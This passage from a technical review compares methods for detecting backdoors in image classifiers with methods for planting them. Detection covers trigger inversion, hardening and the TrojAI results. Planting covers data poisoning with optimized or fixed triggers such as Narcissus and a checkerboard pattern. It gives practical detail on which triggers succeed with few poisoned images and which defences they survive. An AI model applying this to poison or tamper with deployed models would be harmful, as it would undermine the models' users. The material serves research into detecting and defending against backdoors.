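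Tao and colleagues replaced the Neural Cleanse search in the K-Arm scanner with their own and left the rest of the scanner unchanged. They tested both versions on models from TrojAI, a research programme that gave teams clean and poisoned models to tell apart, run by the American intelligence agency IARPA. They took 100 models from each of three rounds, half of them poisoned. The models sorted synthetic traffic signs on real backgrounds into 5 to 45 classes, and the triggers were patches such as single-coloured polygons. The table shows accuracy and the average time per model.

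| Search used in K-Arm | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 85%, 210 s | 91%, 183 s | 87%, 292 s |
| Two variables | 85%, 231 s | 92%, 198 s | 89%, 320 s |

The new search corrected a net three decisions in 300, which could easily be due to chance, and took 8% to 10% longer. Choosing which labels to search appears to matter far more, because TABOR, another scanner built on Neural Cleanse, reached only 55% to 60% and took more than eight hours per model.

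This is a small gain for a method whose triggers on a clean ImageNet model were much smaller than those of Neural Cleanse. Tao and colleagues point out that K-Arm's accuracy was already high. A second reason may be that the anomaly index of every class stays the same if a better search shrinks all the triggers by the same factor. Scanning improves only if the search shrinks the backdoored class's trigger by a larger factor than the others.

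That seems to have happened with WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the picture instead of adding a patch. Tao and colleagues scanned published WaNet models for four datasets with a threshold of 2. Neural Cleanse detected none of them because it found only large triggers for the target class, no different from those of clean classes. The two-variable method detected all of them. According to Tao and colleagues, the models had learned to respond to low-level features such as curly lines, and a small patch can substitute for these features.

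There is less evidence on other unusual backdoors. On one CIFAR-10 model with a faint trigger spread over the whole picture, the index was 0.77 with Neural Cleanse and 2.28 with the two-variable method, just above the threshold. Tao and colleagues had to reimplement this attack, and their trigger was larger than the published one. They also tested two MNIST models trained to resist scanning, one by Neural Cleanse and the other by their own search. The two-variable method detected both, with indices of 3.04 and 3.37.

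### Training a model on its own triggers

A defender can also use generated triggers to make a model harder to exploit. Tao and colleagues call this hardening. The model trains on pictures that contain the triggers but have correct labels, so it learns to ignore the triggers. They measured the result by class distance, which is the size of the smallest trigger found in three searches that makes the model classify 90% of 100 pictures from one class as another. A larger distance means that an attacker needs a more conspicuous pattern.

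They left out the Carlini-Wagner attack because hardening requires many new triggers during training. Hardening a CIFAR-10 ResNet-20 with the two-variable method took 64 minutes. On such images, the adapted Carlini-Wagner attack needs about two minutes per trigger before it starts removing pixels, so in the same time it could have completed this first stage for only about 32 triggers.

The next table shows results averaged over six networks, two each for CIFAR-10, SVHN and LISA (a set of American traffic signs). Distance was measured with both Neural Cleanse and the two-variable method.

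| Triggers used in training | Increase in distance, by Neural Cleanse | Increase in distance, by two variables | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted UAP | 18% | 9% | 1.7 points |
| Neural Cleanse, computed beforehand | 24% | 32% | 0.8 points |
| Neural Cleanse, recomputed during training | 69% | 90% | 0.8 points |
| Two variables, recomputed during training | 73% | 106% | 1.1 points |

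Most of the improvement comes from computing new triggers as the model changes. Doing this with Neural Cleanse nearly tripled its effect, whereas switching to the two-variable method added only 4 to 16 points. The two-variable method has an advantage when it is also used to measure the results, but it scored slightly higher on the other measure too. The UAP did poorly partly because the test measures resistance to a few strongly changed pixels, which training against faint changes to the whole picture may not improve.

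Natural triggers remained after hardening. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-20, hardening raised the average distance from 44 to 101 pixels, but a patch covering a tenth of the picture could still change most labels.

### A scanner that starts from a universal perturbation

Neural Cleanse starts its trigger search from random values. In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) start from a targeted UAP computed on the suspect model, because they expect it to already contain traces of a planted shortcut. For each class $t$, their scanner works as follows.

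1. Compute a targeted UAP with the loop of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, using DeepFool corrections towards $t$, until it reaches a success rate of 60% on a few hundred clean pictures.
2. Split the UAP into a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$ whose product equals it.
3. Adjust both for 500 steps to lower

$$L(x',t) - \mathrm{SSIM}(x,x') + \|m\|_1$$

4. Compare the sizes of the finished triggers across classes and look for an outlier.

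SSIM is a standard score for how similar two pictures look, so the second term keeps the triggered picture $x'$ close to the original. In one ResNet-18 with a planted patch, the trigger for the target class had a size of 4.49, while the triggers for the other classes averaged 53.76.

Xu and colleagues argue that Neural Cleanse fails on elaborate triggers because it optimizes only the mask. Neural Cleanse optimizes the pattern too, but the pattern changes slowly wherever the mask is faint. This would explain why the pattern in their example hardly changed from its random start.

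They tested 240 models, 195 for CIFAR-10 and 45 for ten classes of ImageNet. The "latent" backdoor in the table is designed to survive retraining for a new task. The input-aware attack gives each picture its own trigger.

| Models | Universal Soldier | Neural Cleanse | TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, wrongly flagged | 0 of 65 | 0 of 65 | 1 of 65 |
| Patch backdoor, detected | 142 of 145 | 137 of 145 | 132 of 145 |
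| Latent backdoor, detected | 14 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Input-aware backdoor, detected | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

These results add up to 171 of 175 backdoored models detected, although the paper's conclusion gives 157 of 160. Universal Soldier detected 23 more models than Neural Cleanse, and 15 of those had the input-aware backdoor. The two methods performed similarly on ordinary patches.

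The ranking reversed on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. Universal Soldier missed 5 of 30 backdoored models, while the other methods missed none. Universal Soldier and Neural Cleanse each wrongly flagged 3 of 15 clean models, and TABOR flagged 2. Xu and colleagues attribute Universal Soldier's poorer results to its having only 300 clean images, fewer than ten for each of the 43 classes. The other methods had the entire training set, so a shortage of images cannot explain their false alarms.

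On ImageNet, Universal Soldier took about four and a half minutes per class, compared with 18 to 25 for Neural Cleanse and 34 to 49 for TABOR. Part of the difference presumably comes from using 500 pictures instead of the full training set. The figure also appears to leave out the time to compute the UAP, since Xu and colleagues argue that one UAP can serve for many models of similar architecture. Reusing a UAP conflicts with their reason for using one, because a UAP computed on another model cannot contain traces of a backdoor that only the suspect model has. It may still be a better starting point than random noise.

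### False alarms from natural triggers

The scanning argument holds only if clean classes have large triggers. The study of natural backdoors in normally trained models found many exceptions, including the small patch on a clean VGG16. Suppose the model in the ten-class example is clean, and its smallest trigger is a natural one of 20 pixels instead of a planted one of 9. That trigger's anomaly index is 5.2, so the scanner reports a backdoor even though nobody planted one.

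Natural triggers can also hide a planted one. If four of the other classes in the example had natural triggers of 12, 15, 20 and 25 pixels instead of triggers of 44 to 50, the typical distance from the median would be larger. The planted trigger's index would then fall to about 1, and the scanner would pass the backdoored model as clean.

Many small triggers of this kind consist of class features. Xu and colleagues give the wings of an airplane as an example. When they removed the penalty on mask size and searched a backdoored MNIST model, the results for clean classes tended to show features of the digits, while the result for the target class showed features of the planted trigger. On harder datasets, a class feature can be as small as a trigger, and the search may then return the feature even for the backdoored class. In *Isolate Trigger*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that,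 for face recognition, Neural Cleanse tended to generate a face instead of the planted pattern.

A larger generation set or a better optimizer cannot fully solve this problem, because the natural trigger works. A buyer who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with a model would need further evidence, such as clean models of the same architecture trained on similar data.

### Other patterns that activate a planted backdoor

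Even if a model contains an injected backdoor, the recovered pattern may not resemble the planted one. In *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) showed that someone who doesn't know the planted trigger can combine PGD with human judgment to find others that work at least as well.

1. Build a smoothed version of the classifier, which adds random noise to the picture, removes it with a separate denoising network, and takes the most common prediction over many repetitions.
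2. Run untargeted PGD on this version with a large L2 limit. Smoothing makes the resulting changes look less like noise and more like recognizable shapes and colours.
3. Look for conspicuous patches of colour in the adversarial examples.
4. Cut out a patch of 30 by 30 pixels, or fill one with a colour from it, and paste it onto other pictures.

PGD works on one picture at a time here, but the pasted patch is the same for every picture, so it counts as a trigger. The table compares the attack success rates (ASRs, in per cent) of these patches, the planted trigger and random crops from the same adversarial examples, for ImageNet classifiers with two or five classes. BadNet is the basic poisoning attack of Gu and colleagues, and the other two attacks hide the poison better.

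| Attack and number of classes | Planted trigger | Chosen patch | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, two | 91.6 | 98.8 | 20.4 |
| BadNet, five | 72.6 | 89.2 | 11.0 |
| Hidden trigger, two | 94.0 | 99.8 | 14.9 |
| Hidden trigger, five | 74.6 | 82.3 | 14.3 |
| Clean-label, two | 90.0 | 93.8 | 8.2 |
| Clean-label, five | 59.0 | 67.9 | 18.0 |

The chosen patch did better than the planted trigger every time. For at least one classifier, the reported figure comes from the best of several patches the group tried, which slightly favours the new triggers. On 80 poisoned TrojAI models, 20 from each of four rounds, the average ASR fell from 98.8% in the first round to 82.2% in the fourth, as the planted backdoors became more complex.

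Sun and colleagues also tested whether other people could use the method. Five participants who knew some machine learning but were new to backdoors correctly sorted 89% of TrojAI models into clean and poisoned. A second group of five, who saw adversarial examples of the unsmoothed classifier, sorted 68% correctly. The first group's patches had an ASR of 97% on poisoned models and 6% on clean ones.

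That low figure for clean models supports the claim that the patches used the planted backdoor. But it does not rule out effective triggers in clean models, because participants cut patches from a few pictures by eye and never optimized them over a set of images. A direct search found such a trigger on the clean VGG16.

### Targeted PGD and a missing control

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, from March 2026, takes up the same idea with automatic attacks and covers four kinds of backdoor: a white square, a faint overlaid picture, WaNet's warping and the input-aware attack. Untargeted PGD did not favour the backdoor's target class. On CIFAR-10 models, the target was among the labels it produced least often, at 1.03% for one WaNet model. Untargeted PGD crosses the nearest class boundary, so a model whose adversarial examples avoid a particular class may still have a backdoor.

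Targeted PGD often reached the backdoor class, as the following ASRs (%) for ResNet-18 show. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images.

| Dataset and L-infinity limit | White square | Overlay | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98.2 | 97.0 | 99.1 | 22.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 32/255 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 93.6 |
| TinyImageNet, 8/255 | 34.5 | 91.5 | 50.6 | 10.7 |
| TinyImageNet, 32/255 | 93.2 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 68.8 |

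The paper describes the perturbations as alternative triggers, but PGD computed a new one for each picture, so in the terms used here they are targeted adversarial examples. The paper leaves perturbations shared across pictures to future work.

A high success rate for a single picture is also weak evidence of a backdoor, because a similar attack nearly always reached its target class in Carlini and Wagner's tests on an ordinary network. The 2026 paper does not report results for targeted PGD on its own clean models, so its figures cannot show how much the backdoor helped the attack.

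The paper recognizes that PGD may reach the target class by some other route, and proposes a feature-guided attack to rule this out. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the values in a late layer of the network, and let $d$ be the average direction in which the planted trigger moves them, scaled to length 1. The attack takes PGD steps that raise

$$\log F(x)_t + \beta\, \varphi(x)\cdot d$$

The second term rewards moving the picture's internal representation in the same direction as the planted trigger does. The attack therefore aligned more closely with $d$ than plain PGD did. But its ASR was slightly lower than plain PGD's in eleven of twelve comparisons on ResNet-18 with a limit of 32/255, and equal in the other.

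Alignment with $d$ is also inconclusive. The paper's analysis finds that moving along $d$ mainly raises the target's raw score, and any successful targeted attack has to raise that score relative to the others. A useful control would be to measure alignment in a clean model, replacing $d$ with the direction from other classes to real pictures of class $t$. Computing $d$ also requires the planted trigger, which a scanner does not have.

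The most consequential claim, made in the introduction, is that alternative triggers still reach an ASR above 90% after a defence has disabled the original trigger and seems to have removed the backdoor. The tables report lower ASRs for two of the defences, both tested on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. One fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons, and the other trains it to match the internal attention of a clean model.

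| Defence | Planted trigger afterwards | Feature-guided attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbing neurons (BAN) | 9–21% | 74–87% |
| Matching a clean model (NAD) | 8–10% | 63–85% |

The researchers report higher figures in a different test, where they fine-tuned models on the alternative triggers themselves with correct labels. After this fine-tuning, new feature-guided perturbations limited to 8/255 still had an ASR of 95% to 99% for three of the four backdoors on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The ASR was only 10% for the input-aware backdoor.

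These results show that a low ASR for the planted trigger is not enough to call a model safe. It is less certain that the backdoor itself survives, because a repaired model may just be as vulnerable to targeted PGD as any ordinary network. Running the same attack on a clean model would show how much of the 63% to 87% is due to this ordinary vulnerability. The shared patches of Sun and colleagues are stronger evidence that many patterns can activate one backdoor, but they did not test those patches on repaired models.

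### What the TrojAI programme concluded

IARPA's final report on the programme, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares trigger inversion with weight analysis, which checks a model's parameters for statistical irregularities without running the model. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the teams had reference models for comparison. On large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out. Reese and colleagues call inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew, but also computationally intensive. Guangyu Shen and Xiangyu Zhang, who co-wrote the paper on the two-variable method, took part in the programme and are among the report's many authors.

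The report confirms that natural triggers are a problem and attributes them to misleading shortcuts in training data, such as the grass in most pictures of cows. They complicate detection, but the report also treats them as flaws worth finding, because an attacker could exploit them too. Methods that worked on images often failed on language models until the teams substantially reworked them. Removing a backdoor without damaging normal performance remains an unsolved problem, and a defender who has reduced the threat cannot be certain that the model is clean.

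### How many queries a search needs

All these scanners need the model's weights. A customer who can only send pictures to a model and read its labels has to search for a trigger by trial and error. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, October 2026) studies how many queries this takes. Hwang and Seok accept any trigger whose ASR reaches a chosen threshold $\tau$, whether or not it is the planted one.

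Random sampling provides a simple baseline. If a share $\rho$ of candidate triggers works, and no candidate's ASR lies within $\eta$ of the threshold, then the search succeeds with probability at least $1-\delta$ when it tests $K$ candidates on $r$ pictures each:

$$K = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\rho}\ln\frac{2}{\delta} \right\rceil, \qquad r = \left\lceil \frac{1}{2\eta^2}\ln\frac{4K}{\delta} \right\rceil$$

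With $\rho=0.01$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the search requires 369 candidates and 515 pictures for each, or about 190,000 queries. When alternative triggers are common, the planted one is hard to identify, but $\rho$ is larger, so finding a trigger that works takes fewer queries.

A search that uses each answer to choose the next query can do much better, but the ASR alone does not determine by how much. Hwang and Seok construct two families of $H$ possible models. Each model in a family has its own working trigger, and the searcher knows the family but not which model is in use. Both families have the same ASR for every model and trigger, and across each family a given query returns each label equally often. The families differ only in which wrong labels each model returns when a trigger fails.

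In the "fast" family, the wrong labels divide most of the remaining models in half, so each query can reveal one binary digit of the model's number. In the "slow" family, a query can at worst rule out only one model from a difficult group. The numbers of queries needed to guarantee success are

$$Q_{\text{fast}} = \log_2\frac{2H}{3}, \qquad Q_{\text{slow}} = \frac{H}{3}-1$$

for the family sizes $H=12, 24, 48$ and so on, doubling each time. For 24 models the fast family needs 4 queries and the slow one 7, and for 48 models they need 5 and 15. If the searcher learns only whether the label was the target, both families need $H-1$ queries, or 47 for 48 models.

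Hwang and Seok trained CIFAR-10 networks that reproduced both families at the three smallest sizes. All 6,048 responses they checked matched the design, and every network classified at least 94.52% of clean test pictures correctly. But they chose the families to prove that ASR cannot determine the number of queries, and they gave the searcher a short public list of possible triggers. A real scanner has no such list, and a scanner with access to the weights gets far more information from each gradient than from a single label. The formulas therefore do not predict how much work it takes to scan an ordinary model.

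## 2022 to 2026: whether optimized triggers justify their cost in poisoning

A scanner has to search for a trigger because the model it examines is already trained. An attacker who poisons training data can either optimize a trigger or choose a fixed pattern, since a network can learn both. Optimizing the trigger makes sense only if poisoning adds to the effect the perturbation already has on a clean model, and if the result outperforms a fixed pattern, which requires no optimization.

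### Narcissus: a trigger from the target class alone

Shared PGD normally takes pictures from other classes and pushes them towards the target class $t$. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, kept the search but changed the pictures. Their generation set $X_t$ contains only pictures that already belong to $t$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \sum_{x \in X_t} L_{\text{sur}}(x+\delta,\,t)$$

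Here $L_{\text{sur}}$ is the loss on a surrogate model, and an adaptive optimizer replaces the signed steps.

The change accounts for attackers who may not have access to all the training data. When a victim collects faces from many people, each contributor can poison some pictures but may not know who else is in the dataset. The attacker in this study has pictures of the target class and some similar public pictures. The surrogate trains on the public pictures, then briefly on the target class. For CIFAR-10, the public pictures came from Tiny-ImageNet and shared no class with the victim's data. Even without training on the target class, the surrogate produced a trigger with an ASR of 85.88%.

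The poisoned pictures keep their correct labels. The attacker limited the trigger's strength to 16/255 in training and tripled it to 48/255 at test time. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent and the number of poisoned pictures for three datasets. PubFig contains photographs of 83 well-known people.

| Attack | Labels | CIFAR-10, 25 pictures | PubFig, 3 pictures | Tiny-ImageNet, 50 pictures |
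|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | correct | 97.4 | 99.9 | 85.8 |
| Turner and colleagues | correct | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| BadNets patch | correct | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| BadNets patch | changed | 88.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Faint overlaid picture | changed | 78.0 | 30.2 | 0.5 |

These numbers are 0.05% of the training set for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet and 0.024% for PubFig. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.20%, compared with 95.59% for a clean model.

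The results are hard to reconcile with Turner and colleagues' finding that poison works better on harder pictures, because the Narcissus trigger makes its pictures easier to classify. Zeng and colleagues attribute the trigger's success to its direction, which they say points towards the inside of the target class and depends little on the boundaries with other classes. A network trained from scratch might learn such a feature early, before it learns much else about the class. But the trigger might also have much of its effect without any poisoning, particularly at 48/255.

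The same results include an ASR of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 model. This single figure is listed alongside eight different attacks, so it may not apply to the Narcissus trigger at its test strength.

### CLIP as the surrogate

Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, also assume that the attacker has only part of the victim's data. They avoid training a surrogate by using CLIP, a public model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Given one text per class, such as "a photo of a dog", CLIP can classify pictures using any list of class names.

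Their CLIP-UAP is a targeted universal perturbation computed on this classifier, so the attacker needs a new one for each target class. A second trigger, CLIP-CFA, has no target. Let $E(x)$ be CLIP's internal representation of picture $x$, and let $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ be the cosine similarity between two representations. The search looks for a bounded $\delta$ that raises

$$\frac{\langle E(x+\delta),\,E(x_1+\delta)\rangle}{\langle E(x+\delta),\,E(x)\rangle}$$

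over pairs of different pictures $x$ and $x_1$. This makes triggered pictures resemble one another and differ from their own originals. Both searches use PGD.

On CIFAR-100 with a VGG-16 network, when the attacker had only a limited number of pictures, CLIP-UAP reached an ASR of 98.4% and CLIP-CFA 98.8%, compared with 87.8% for a BadNets patch and 82.5% for a faint overlaid picture. Computing a trigger gained 11 to 16 points in this test, but aiming it at the target class worked no better than making it distinctive. The attacker also changed the labels of the poisoned pictures, which makes the task easier. The group's preliminary tests of older triggers mostly poisoned 1% or 2% of the data, 20 to 40 times the Narcissus rate on CIFAR-10.

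Poisoning was again much harder when the pictures kept their correct labels. Li and colleagues first perturbed the poisoned pictures so that CLIP gave every class an equal score, much as Zhao and colleagues had done with videos. On VGG-16 this raised the ASR of CLIP-UAP by 110%. An increase that large is possible only from an ASR below 48%, so the computed trigger alone must have failed on most pictures.

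### The same trigger on a clean model

None of these figures separates the effect of the learned backdoor from the effect the trigger could have without it. *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) measured the two separately for attacks on knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to imitate a large "teacher". The attacker publishes a backdoored teacher, and the victim uses it to train a student on clean data.

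For any model, they compute how much the trigger raises the share of pictures assigned to $t$:

$$T = \Pr[C(A(x))=t] - \Pr[C(x)=t]$$

They call a trigger weak if $T$ is at most about 10 percentage points on a clean model. $T$ counts all pictures, including those of the target class, so with ten balanced classes it cannot get far above 90.

They applied this to ADBA and to their own attack, BackWeak. ADBA is an earlier attack that computes its trigger with a surrogate student. BackWeak stops pushing the trigger towards $t$ whenever the trigger's ASR on a clean teacher exceeds 5%. Both triggers had a limit of about 8/255. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for a ResNet-34 teacher and one of the three students they tested.

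| Trigger and network | ASR, clean model | ASR, backdoored model | $T$, clean model | $T$, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA, teacher | 94.4 | 97.6 | 85.1 | 71.3 |
| ADBA, MobileNet-V2 student | 95.6 | 91.6 | 86.4 | 70.8 |
| BackWeak, teacher | 4.9 | 100.0 | 3.2 | 89.0 |
| BackWeak, MobileNet-V2 student | 3.7 | 97.5 | 2.0 | 87.8 |

The ADBA trigger worked better on a clean student than on one trained from a backdoored teacher, and the attack cut the teacher's clean accuracy from 90.6% to 73.8%. An attacker would have lost almost nothing by skipping the poisoning and adding the trigger to a clean model's input images. An attack success rate of 97.6% is weak evidence of a successful backdoor when the same trigger reaches 94.4% on a clean model.

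Wang and Zhao draw a similar conclusion about SCAR, an attack meant to stay inactive in the teacher and appear in the student. They ran a simplified version at several strengths. At 8/255, the trigger had a $T$ of 14.4 on a clean teacher, and the students' ASR was below 5%. At 32/255, $T$ was 89.8 and the students' ASR was 84% to 88%. When they used a weak trigger instead, the students' ASR was about 2%. Wang and Zhao infer that SCAR mainly trains the teacher to ignore a strong universal perturbation, and that the students do not inherit this resistance.

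This evidence is limited because the pair had to reimplement ADBA, whose code was not public, and used a simplified SCAR, which may not behave like the complete attack. The attacker in these tests also controls the teacher's entire training, which is far more control than someone who contributes a few poisoned pictures has. The measurements therefore provide little direct evidence about Narcissus or CLIP-UAP, though the method applies to both.

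### The before-and-after control

ADBA's results on 50 ImageNet classes show why comparing two ASRs is not quite enough. The trigger had an ASR of 1.2% on a clean teacher and 90.1% on the backdoored teacher, an apparent gain of 89 points. But clean accuracy fell from 74.1% to 27.3%, and $T$ was only 17.6. The backdoored teacher must have been assigning roughly 70% of pictures to the target class without the trigger.

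The gain $G$ used above for the first poisoning studies, which is the ASR after poisoning minus the ASR before, misses this. Replacing each ASR with $T$ corrects it:

$$\Delta = T_{\text{poisoned}} - T_{\text{clean}}$$

For the two teachers on CIFAR-10, this is $-13.8$ points for ADBA and $+85.8$ for BackWeak. When poisoning barely changes the predictions on clean images, $G$ has nearly the same value.

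As with AdvDoor, the clean model should be a copy of the victim, and both models must receive the trigger at the same strength. Narcissus therefore needs this comparison at both 16/255 and 48/255. Strength can matter a lot. When the limit on SCAR's trigger doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, its $T$ on a clean teacher rose from 14.4 to 69.7. But SCAR's trigger was computed on that same teacher, while a Narcissus surrogate trains on different data, so Narcissus may have much less effect on a clean victim.

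An attacker can also build the control into the search, as BackWeak does with its 5% threshold. Similarly, 2025 work on revocable backdoors included a loss term that requires the trigger to have no effect on a clean model.

A low result on the clean model shows that poisoning matters, but not that the trigger had to be computed. Wang and Zhao replaced their trigger with a plain white 5-by-5-pixel square, whose $T$ on a clean teacher was 0.6. After the same fine-tuning, its ASR was 98.5% on the teacher and 75% to 91% on the students, depending on the distillation method. The computed trigger reached 97% to 99% on the same students, an advantage of 6 to 22 points in this test, although the two triggers differ in size as well as design.

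The way the attacker trained the teacher mattered more. With the same computed trigger, changing only the learning rate raised one student's attack success rate from about 4% to 97%.

One of Wang and Zhao's tests does support Liao and colleagues' idea that a network learns a trigger more easily if the trigger already moves pictures part of the way toward the target class. On the ImageNet classes, they allowed the trigger more effect on a clean teacher by raising $T$ from 6.7 to 21.3. The students' ASR rose from 43% to 89% with one distillation method, from 75% to 95% with another, and from 88% to 96% with the third. The largest gain is the least reliable, because changing only the trigger's size limit had moved the same student's ASR between 43% and 73% with no clear pattern.

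### Checkerboard: no search at all

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, argue that a trigger for correctly labelled pictures should stand out from the ways in which pictures naturally vary. They measure this with a ratio from statistics, the squared shift that a pattern causes divided by the natural variation in the same direction. For a pattern $\delta$ of strength $\alpha$, the best achievable ratio is

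$$S(\delta) = \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of natural pictures, which records how much each pixel varies and how closely pixels vary together.

Suppose, for example, that two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Brightening both by 1 gives $\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta = 2/1.9 \approx 1.05$, while brightening one and darkening the other by 1 gives $2/0.1 = 20$. Opposite changes are about 19 times as conspicuous by this measure because neighbouring pixels usually get brighter or darker together.

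The attacker does not know $\Sigma$, so Yang and colleagues replace its inverse with a simple model in which each pixel resembles its four neighbours. Under that model, $S$ is highest when every pixel changes in the opposite direction from its neighbours, forming a checkerboard with one-pixel squares. The proof applies only to $S$ under this model, and the group tested separately whether a network learns this pattern best.

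On CIFAR-10, they poisoned 20 pictures (0.04% of the training set), keeping the correct labels and using a perturbation limit of 10/255. The figures below are ASRs in per cent, averaged over five ResNet-18 networks. SIG is an older attack whose trigger is a fixed, faint wave pattern. The other attacks compute perturbations or train networks to generate them.

| Attack | Test strength 10/255 | Test strength 15/255 |
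|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 95.7 | 99.8 |
| GenBound | 10.2 | 11.7 |
| Hybrid | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| COMBAT | 6.1 | 23.2 |
| Invisible Poison | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Turner and colleagues | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Narcissus | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| SIG | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Yang and colleagues also compared attack success rate (ASR) before and after poisoning. The checkerboard had an ASR of 5.2% on clean models at both strengths, so poisoning added about 90 points at 10/255. Poisoning did not reduce clean accuracy.

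The advantage held on three other datasets, though it was smaller on large pictures. With 50 poisoned pictures on CIFAR-100, the checkerboard reached 96.4%, while the best computed trigger, Narcissus, reached 11.4%. On 100 ImageNet classes with a limit of 16/255, the checkerboard reached 83.8% and COMBAT reached 57.7%. The ImageNet test needed 520 poisoned pictures, which is 0.4% of the dataset but 40% of the target class. An attack called BAAT, which edits visible attributes of a picture with a generative model, reached 93.4%, but it has no comparable limit on how much it changes the picture.

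A fixed pattern alone is not enough. Under the same conditions on CIFAR-10, random noise reached 0.6%, a checkerboard with squares two pixels wide 33.9%, horizontal stripes 58.4% and vertical stripes 84.0%.

These results also reveal gaps in the theory. Horizontal and vertical stripes have the same score on a square picture under the eight-neighbour model that motivates them, but their ASRs differ by 26 points. When the group estimated $\Sigma$ from the training pictures and searched for a pattern with a high $S$, the ASR was 10.2% if the three colours could vary separately and 93.5% if they had to change together. Letting the colours vary separately cannot lower the best possible $S$, so $S$ alone cannot predict what a network will learn. Much of the pattern's success depends on restricting it to changes in brightness, and the group justifies this restriction with a general argument about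 which features networks can use.

### Two very different results for Narcissus

Zeng and colleagues report an attack success rate of 97.4% for Narcissus with 25 poisoned images, while Yang and colleagues measured 0.5% with 20. The five extra images are unlikely to explain the gap. The perturbation limits differ much more, since the original test allowed 16/255 in training and 48/255 at test time, and the target classes differ too. Yang and colleagues computed the triggers on a surrogate with the victim's architecture, which should have made the triggers more effective.

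A second comparison makes the discrepancy harder to explain. Yang and colleagues poisoned 500 CIFAR-10 images and used the published settings of each competing attack. Narcissus reached an ASR of 50.1%, about half of what the Narcissus paper reports with a twentieth of the poison. Perhaps the target class matters a great deal, or the two groups handled the stronger test trigger differently. Otherwise, one of the implementations may not match its description.

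In that comparison, the old wave pattern reached 92.5%, about the same as GenBound at 93.1% and COMBAT at 92.2%, while the checkerboard reached 100%. The perturbations differed in size, so the ranking means little, but a fixed trigger did not need an exceptional pattern when 1% of the data carried it.

Yang and colleagues ran all the competing methods themselves, so their figures are not an independent replication of any result, including their own 95.7%. The checkerboard averaged a 93.0% ASR across all ten CIFAR-10 target classes, so a lucky choice of class probably doesn't explain its performance. An error or a poor setting in one of the baselines is harder to rule out, and the Narcissus results are a reason to check.

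### Optimized or fixed?

Computing time is a weak argument against optimized triggers, because someone who plants a single backdoor can wait a day for a trigger that works better. On one RTX 4090 graphics card, preparing the poison for most of the computed attacks took between 1,000 and 100,000 seconds (roughly 17 minutes to 28 hours), including training the surrogate. The checkerboard took less than a tenth of a second.

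Needing data and a surrogate is a larger drawback, because it can also lower the ASR. A computed trigger may overfit the surrogate and fail on the victim. A fixed trigger like the checkerboard avoids this problem, but its ASR still depends on the victim's architecture. With 20 poisoned images, the checkerboard's ASR was 98.8% on DenseNet-121 and 92.1% on VGG16, but only 50.2% and 35.8% on two small transformers.

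Its fine pattern is also fragile. Moderately blurring the input images reduced the ASR to almost zero on CIFAR-10 and to about 10% to 13% on the ImageNet classes. A defender can also know a fixed pattern in advance. When Yang and colleagues estimated the checkerboard in each input and subtracted it, the ASR fell to about half. Computed triggers vary with the surrogate and the target, so a defender must find them before subtracting them. But they are not necessarily more robust. Blurring hurt Liao and colleagues' computed trigger much more than their drawn grid, and Zeng and colleagues found that a detector for fine, high-frequency patterns could identify the basic version of Narcissus.

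Most of the earlier evidence for optimization compares a computed trigger with an arbitrary one. Gao and colleagues showed that SIBA's sparse trigger far outperformed random noise of the same size when the poisoned pictures had changed labels. Yang and colleagues' tests suggest that noise is too weak a baseline, because it failed completely where stripes and a checkerboard worked. These comparisons show that the pattern matters, but not that an attacker has to compute it. CLIP-CFA's success without a target class supports the same conclusion, since it too made the trigger distinctive instead of pushing pictures towards one label.

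A new optimized trigger for poisoned training should have to beat the best fixed pattern of the same strength. The checkerboard currently has the better results under tight limits, but the evidence for it would be much more convincing if another group first measured each trigger on a clean copy of the victim model, then compared the checkerboard with Narcissus at both sets of published strengths.
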